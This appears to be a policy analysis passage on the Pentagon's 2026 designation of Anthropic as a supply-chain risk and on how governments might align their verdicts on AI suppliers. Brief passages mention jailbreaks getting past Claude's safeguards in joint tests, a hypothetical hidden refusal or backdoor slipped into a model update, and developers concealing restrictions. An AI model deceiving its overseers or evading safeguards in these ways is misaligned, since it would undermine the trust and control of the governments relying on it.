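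The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract mostly holds the Pentagon to rules that already bind it. Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even to lawful uses, which the Pentagon would not accept. OpenAI said its contract referred to the rules as they stood when it signed. Otherwise, the Pentagon could loosen the limit by rewriting its own policy. Google's safeguard appears weaker still. The reported agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and requires it to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

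OpenAI also kept control over its deployed models that Anthropic had given up. It runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, decides which safety software surrounds them, and has its own security-cleared staff involved. Anthropic hands Claude Gov over and can't see or change it afterwards. If Pentagon officials had mainly feared that a supplier could change or shut off its models, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried them more. They accepted it, which suggests that they cared more about the contract terms, or about which company was asking for them.

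The dates only partly support the idea that the threat of designation made Anthropic's rivals sign. xAI agreed before Hegseth designated anyone. OpenAI announced its deal hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, and Google reportedly signed in April, so both knew what could happen if they refused. But OpenAI had removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google had dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. All three rivals were moving towards military work before the dispute and would probably have wanted the contracts anyway.

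### Support from competitors' staff and trade groups

Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, writing in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit on 13 March, two weeks after Trump's post. In a similar brief to the California court, 38 people in the AI field argued that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among those best placed to understand how AI could go catastrophically wrong. AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, and this support is some evidence that researchers value restrictions like Anthropic's, though it doesn't show that anyone changed jobs.

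OpenAI and Google did not sign a brief in Washington in their own names. But OpenAI said publicly that the Pentagon should not have designated Anthropic, and Altman asked officials to offer every developer the same contract terms. Taking that position did OpenAI little harm and was also sensible self-defence, since OpenAI could be involved in the next dispute.

Four trade associations reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April. They said their members had spent weeks working out what the social media posts meant and whether they would have to re-engineer products. The associations also warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. That warning is a prediction, and the largest AI developers have not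 behaved that way so far, since they took Pentagon work during the dispute. However, a gradual retreat by smaller firms would be hard to see, because a company that never bids leaves no record.

A group of investors who choose companies partly by their values, including the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, also signed a brief supporting Anthropic. Rao had predicted that the designation would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. Friendly investors could offset some of that increase, but signing a brief costs them much less than buying shares.

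### How contractors widened the ban

Many contractors reacted before anyone had settled what the law required. Until Lin's order of 26 March, defence contractors that had built Claude into their work were reviewing their dependence on it, and many were looking for ways to end it. The companies in the trade associations' brief also didn't know what to do about products containing material Claude had already helped write. It may be impossible to find every piece of code a chatbot has contributed to over a year, even if removing the chatbot from an office is easy.

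The confusion lasted into the summer. In July, Mayer Brown (2026) reported that several prime contractors, which contract directly with the government, had written their own certification forms for subcontractors. The wording did not always match what the government had asked for, and the firm advised subcontractors to read each form line by line before signing.

A small firm may not have the patience to dispute an overly broad request. Suppose the Pentagon asks a prime contractor to confirm that Claude plays no part in a radar project. To be safe, the contractor sends its subcontractors a form to sign stating that they don't use any Anthropic products. One subcontractor, a 30-person firm that makes circuit boards for the radar, uses Claude for its invoices. It could argue about the form, but canceling a subscription is easier than upsetting its biggest customer. Anthropic loses the sale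 even though no official has banned the firm from using Claude for invoices.

Other governments' verdicts do little to prevent such losses. California's approval may reassure a bank, but the circuit board maker has to satisfy the prime contractor, which has to satisfy the Pentagon. When verdicts conflict, a company that serves several customers will often follow the strictest one in all its work, because keeping two sets of tools costs more than dropping one.

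### Coercion or ordinary purchasing?

Critics think the designation will make other suppliers give in. Judge Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. The trade association CCIA, one of the four behind the April brief, argued after the September ruling that the court had turned a protection against foreign spying into a "potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". If the government can label a supplier a security risk because of its openly stated terms, it can use that threat in every negotiation over software licences.

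Defenders of the government see a customer insisting on what it needs. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) wrote for the America First Policy Institute that private companies should not be able to "dictate the terms of war" to the government. Her colleague Thayer added that a company can't expect to benefit from a place inside military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". An airline would not buy engines from a manufacturer that reserved the right to decide which routes the airline could fly. Hegseth's January memorandum also made the "any lawful use" term general policy, so Anthropic was not the only company that had to accept it.

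At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, gave another reason, a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios. A buyer that accepts two restrictions may face a third after it has built its systems around the product. This is a fair concern in any long contract, and more so for a military customer that can't change suppliers in the middle of a war. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that doesn't trust a model can simply decline to buy it.

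The model helps to separate the two arguments. A developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms should expect to lose the Pentagon's contract (C), which is ordinary purchasing pressure. Even Lin agreed that the Pentagon could buy from another company. The defenders' reasoning also covers some of L, because a customer that has rejected a product may not want to receive it through a subcontractor. But the airline would not forbid its caterers to do business with the engine maker, and the reasoning doesn't extend to the other losses that Hegseth threatened or caused, such as sales to agencies with no role in war.

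The critics were right on that point about February, when Hegseth threatened to cut Anthropic off from every agency and every company affiliated with the Pentagon. Their case is weaker about the law after September, because the surviving designation applies only to Pentagon work, which Anthropic can afford to lose.

Smaller companies are more exposed. A Section 4713 designation, even read as narrowly as possible, would probably close a start-up that made 90% of its sales to the Pentagon and its contractors. Accepting almost any contract term would be better for that start-up than facing a real chance of designation. The large developers have other customers, and they have the staff and money to fight in court for months. Henderson's warning therefore probably applies least to the companies people have in mind when they discuss it.

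### Separate government models

Many developers already offer governments a separate version of their product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025, and xAI launched Grok for Government that July. Some of these versions are mainly ordinary models with added security, but Anthropic built its version, Claude Gov, specifically for national security customers.

A separate model lets a developer keep strict rules for the public and looser ones for trained officials. It would have prevented the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A developer facing conflicting verdicts could also, in principle, sell a less restricted version to a defence ministry and a stricter one to a government that values the restriction.

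Having a separate government version did not protect Anthropic, because the two disputed restrictions applied to that version too. Separate versions work only if the second government and other customers care about how their own copy behaves. If they object to the developer helping with autonomous weapons at all, a different model for the Pentagon won't satisfy them. For example, people stopped using the consumer version of ChatGPT in protest at an OpenAI contract that did not affect that version.

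### Friendlier countries

A developer can also seek customers and open offices in countries whose governments view it more favorably. Britain and Australia both sought closer ties with Anthropic after the designation. But no leading American developer has moved its headquarters abroad to escape such a designation, and there are good reasons to doubt that any will.

Foreign approval is more useful to an American developer for reassuring nervous customers than for avoiding American restrictions. A London office can win British customers, but the company remains under American law, and the Commerce Department could still interrupt the service as it did in June. Moving the whole company would mean relocating staff and finding new computing capacity, and the United States could still restrict exports of American chips to it. The company would also become a foreign supplier, which American procurement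 officials tend to trust less.

### Saying less

The easiest response for a developer is to keep its disagreements with officials private. Lin concluded that officials punished Anthropic largely because it had argued with them in public. A developer that accepts her account might keep the same restrictions but negotiate quietly. The D.C. Circuit saw Anthropic's refusal itself as the cause, which implies that silence would not have helped. A cautious company would probably keep quiet anyway, because doing so might help.

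Companies may also change how they describe their models, because the appeals court counted executives' explanations of Claude's training against Anthropic. Every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests. After September, a lawyer might advise a company to describe those refusals as technical settings and say less about character and values. Buyers would then know less about the model, even though it hadn't changed.

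A developer could go further and leave a restriction out of the contract while still training the model to refuse. The Pentagon told the courts that it feared hidden guardrails, but designating a developer for open limits like Anthropic's gives developers that still believe in such limits slightly more reason to hide them. There is no evidence that any developer has done this, and it would be reckless, because if the government found out, it would confirm what the government had said about sabotage.

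## Could governments make their verdicts consistent?

Conflicting verdicts push developers to satisfy their strictest customer and give them some reason to disclose less about their models. Governments could ease that pressure by testing models together, accepting one another's certificates, publishing the reasons for a designation or changing the law. They have tried some version of each, but none would have settled the whole dispute over Anthropic.

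### Testing models together

In November 2024, British and American testers published their first joint evaluation, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured how much it could help with biology, hacking and software development, and found that known jailbreaks got past its safeguards in most cases. They tested OpenAI's o1 the next month and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. A wider network of government institutes, which began with nine countries and the EU, has run joint exercises on how models behave in different languages and whether agents leak sensitive information. These exercises were partly meant to show how much a result depends on the tester's choices, such as the settings used to run the model.

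Two institutes that use the same model version, prompts and scoring method will rarely disagree about the score. Shared tests also make results easier to believe. An Indian official might discount CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack, because CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American industry. The finding would be much harder to dismiss if testers in London and Singapore had repeated the test and found the same thing.

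A good score still leaves doubt about the model, because testers can find faults but can't promise that they have found them all. In a letter of 29 November 2026, the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will always behave as its makers want (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

A test also can't settle a dispute over a contract. According to the D.C. Circuit, the Pentagon excluded Claude after Anthropic "refused to relax contractual prohibitions" on its use. If the British and American institutes gave Claude 10,000 simulated military tasks and it completed every one, the Pentagon would know that this version worked well, but Anthropic's terms would still rule out two uses. Foreign control raises a similar problem, because a buyer can't learn from a clean test of DeepSeek's app what Chinese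 officials might order later.

Joint testing needs skilled staff, computing power and the cooperation of developers, who mostly give the institutes access to unreleased models voluntarily. They might be less willing if one bad score could get them banned in ten countries at once. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, offers other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise and mentions another £500 million for purposes that include testing advanced AI.

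### Accepting another body's certificate

FedRAMP already lets one American agency reuse another's work. An assessor examines a cloud service once, and since December 2022 the law has required other agencies to presume that the assessment is adequate. This spares suppliers from repeating much the same inspection for every customer. But each agency still decides for itself whether to use the service, and can request more evidence if it shows a need. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could therefore turn down a Claude model the day after Trump's order without disputing anything in Anthropic's FedRAMP file. National security systems are outside the programme, and the Pentagon adds its own requirements to a FedRAMP assessment.

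Countries have a similar arrangement for security products such as firewalls and smart cards. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, a licensed laboratory checks a product against a list of security claims and a national body issues the certificate. About 30 countries recognise these certificates, but since 2014 they have had to accept one another's more demanding evaluations only if the laboratory used requirements that the members had written together. A member may also refuse a certificate when it needs the product to protect classified information.

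This would be hard to copy for AI models. An evaluation often takes months and covers one version, which the developer may have replaced by the time the certificate arrives. A laboratory can check whether a firewall blocks the traffic it should, but nobody can write a complete list of the instructions that might hijack an agent. Governments could more easily recognise certificates for the controls around the model, such as limits on who can access the weights and records of changes to them.

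Certificates also give little information about the supplier. Spain's certification body has approved software for a Huawei 5G base station, but that approval would not have resolved Britain's worry about where Huawei would get its chips. If governments had to accept every certificate, a careless laboratory in one country could let a bad product into all of them.

### Reasons that another government could check

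When the US director of national intelligence banned Acronis in 2025, the public order included no explanation, so an allied government that used the same backup software couldn't tell whether it should worry. A more useful record would include how the harm could happen, evidence that the supplier is able to cause it, a reason to expect harm from this supplier in particular, and the milder measures that officials tried.

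The table applies this to two of the cases.

| What the record should contain | DeepSeek's app on office phones | Claude in Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| The technical route to harm | Prompts travel to servers that Chinese officials can reach | Anthropic trains a hidden refusal into a future version |
| Evidence that the supplier could take it | Logs showing where the data goes | Proof that the Pentagon's own tests could miss the change |
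| A reason to expect it of this supplier | Chinese law lets officials demand the data | Some sign of deception, beyond openly declared limits |
| Milder measures | Running the weights on the agency's own servers | Staying with a tested version, or keeping Claude to office work |

An allied engineer could check much of the DeepSeek column in an afternoon by installing the app and monitoring its network traffic. For the Claude column, the Pentagon's file contained little beyond the first row. If Hegseth had claimed only that Anthropic's declared limits made Claude unsuitable for weapons, he would have needed much less evidence, and an ally could have checked the claim by reading the contract.

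A right of reply catches errors that officials have missed, such as the Pentagon's misread percentage for WuXi. It usually adds a delay of 30 days, which officials can avoid in urgent cases.

Secret intelligence is the main obstacle to consistent verdicts. A government can share it privately with close allies, but they see only what it chooses to send, and the supplier can't respond to it. Officials could at least publish the technical part of their reasoning, since explaining how an update could carry a backdoor seldom reveals a spy's identity. Stricter rules on giving reasons could lead officials to avoid formal designations and quietly tell staff not to buy from a company. That would do the supplier less damage, but outsiders would have no record to check.

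Full records would remove disagreements caused by missing or mistaken evidence, but they would not have settled the disagreement between Belgium and the Netherlands over Kaspersky, which was not about the facts.

### Bills in Congress

American legislators have tried to narrow the grounds for designating a domestic company. In March 2026 Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act, the law Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic. The amendment would have stopped agencies from blacklisting a company for refusing to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm US citizens. A House committee rejected it 25 to 16, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). It might have protected Anthropic's restriction on surveillance better than its restriction on autonomous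 weapons, because the Pentagon would mostly use those weapons abroad.

Representative George Whitesides proposed a more modest change in an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to the House Armed Services Committee's summary, the Pentagon would have to notify domestic suppliers with a security clearance, and let them respond, when it "identifies and acts on" a supply chain risk that affects them. It would also have to report more to Congress. Anthropic would have qualified because of its Top Secret facility clearance. The change would matter most for Section 3252, which gives suppliers no right to notice. Its effect would depend largely on whether the Pentagon had to give notice before excluding a supplier, and whether officials could skip the notice by declaring the matter urgent.

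The provision reported in July, on domestic companies that decline contract terms, goes further. If it covered Section 4713, it would remove the D.C. Circuit's basis for upholding the exclusion of Claude.

None of this is law yet. The House committee approved its version of the defence bill on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, MeriTalk reported. By mid-October, the full House had passed one version and the Senate's armed services committee another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Both chambers must still pass a single compromise text before it goes to the president, and negotiators can drop provisions while drafting it.

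### The EU's retreat from naming countries

The European Commission has gone furthest towards a shared verdict. In January it proposed restricting suppliers controlled by countries that it designates as a cybersecurity concern. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) explains that the proposal would automatically exclude those suppliers from EU funding, standard-setting and public procurement.

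Member states objected for most of the year. In June several ministers called the plan for suppliers the most sensitive part of the law, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*. Tar (2026) reported in *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control* that by July many governments wanted more control over decisions on suppliers and countries. They could also cite a non-binding opinion by Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the EU's highest court, who concluded in an Estonian telecoms case that the Union has no power to decide what a member state's security requires.

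At the end of November, the governments reportedly dropped the power to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from China. Citing Politico, Kitson (2026) wrote in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* that they would keep the power to ban or remove equipment from individual companies. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued that refusing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence. The retreat also shows that joint verdicts are hard to reach, because they need the consent of governments with a lot of trade to lose.

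Judging companies one at a time will take longer, but officials will need evidence about each supplier, not just where it is based. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reports that, under the original proposal, the Commission or any three member states could ask for an EU-wide risk assessment. This would give national officials a common set of facts to debate.

The other dispute is about cost. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports that governments have asked for a more flexible deadline than the three years mobile operators would get to remove listed suppliers' parts. The heads of 17 European operators warned that the removals could use up money they need for 5G and 6G networks. The European Parliament and the governments have yet to agree on a final text. The Parliament's lead negotiator, Markéta Gregorová, also wants member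 states more involved in identifying risky suppliers (Tar, 2026, *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says*), so the final law will probably leave room for national judgment.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. It has four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
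- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands.

This proposal has no agreed text yet. Burnham wants to negotiate the agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, and the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of draft standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Britain is putting the agreement ahead of an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

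The independent checks and incident reports would help most with conflicting verdicts, because buyers in many countries could use them. A G20 agreement would be unusually valuable but also unusually hard to reach, because the members include the United States, China and Russia. It would also have to be more precise about who keeps control than Burnham's principle that humans must always control AI. Hegseth and Amodei could both accept that principle, even though Amodei wanted a person to decide before a weapon fired, while Hegseth wanted his officers, not a supplier, to decide how to use the weapon.

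### The case for separate verdicts

Making every government reach the same verdict would not necessarily make the verdicts more accurate. Suppose five agencies judge a supplier independently, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. At least one will be wrong 41% of the time, but the chance that all five are wrong is only 1 in 100,000. If one office with the same error rate decides for all five, they will all be wrong 10% of the time. The average number of mistaken agencies is the same in both cases, but with separate verdicts, an agency that has made a mistake can see that others disagree and has a reason to look again.

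A central office might hire better experts and cut its error rate to 4%, which is a good argument for sharing expertise. But no other agency could notice the mistakes it still made.

Separate verdicts also let each buyer judge the risks of its own use. A single verdict on Claude would have to cover both missile guidance and letters about farm subsidies. If officials made it strict enough for missile guidance, the Department of Agriculture would needlessly lose a useful tool.

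Shared verdicts could also spread one government's grudge to its allies. Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. If a treaty had obliged allies to copy American designations, Britain and Australia would have had to drop Claude in March, and her ruling would not have lifted their bans. Companies could also have lobbied one government to get a competitor excluded from many countries at once.

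Real agencies are less independent than the ones in the example, as they showed when they removed Claude on Trump's order. Separate reviews are also expensive for small developers, since a start-up that sells to ten governments may have to answer much the same questions ten times. Shared test results and reusable certificates would reduce that expense and still leave the decision to the buyer.

Uniformity makes the most sense where buyers share a system. If allied forces use one network, a compromised model that one of them installs could expose the others, so they need to agree on what may run on it. That agreement doesn't have to cover the software their governments' tax offices use.
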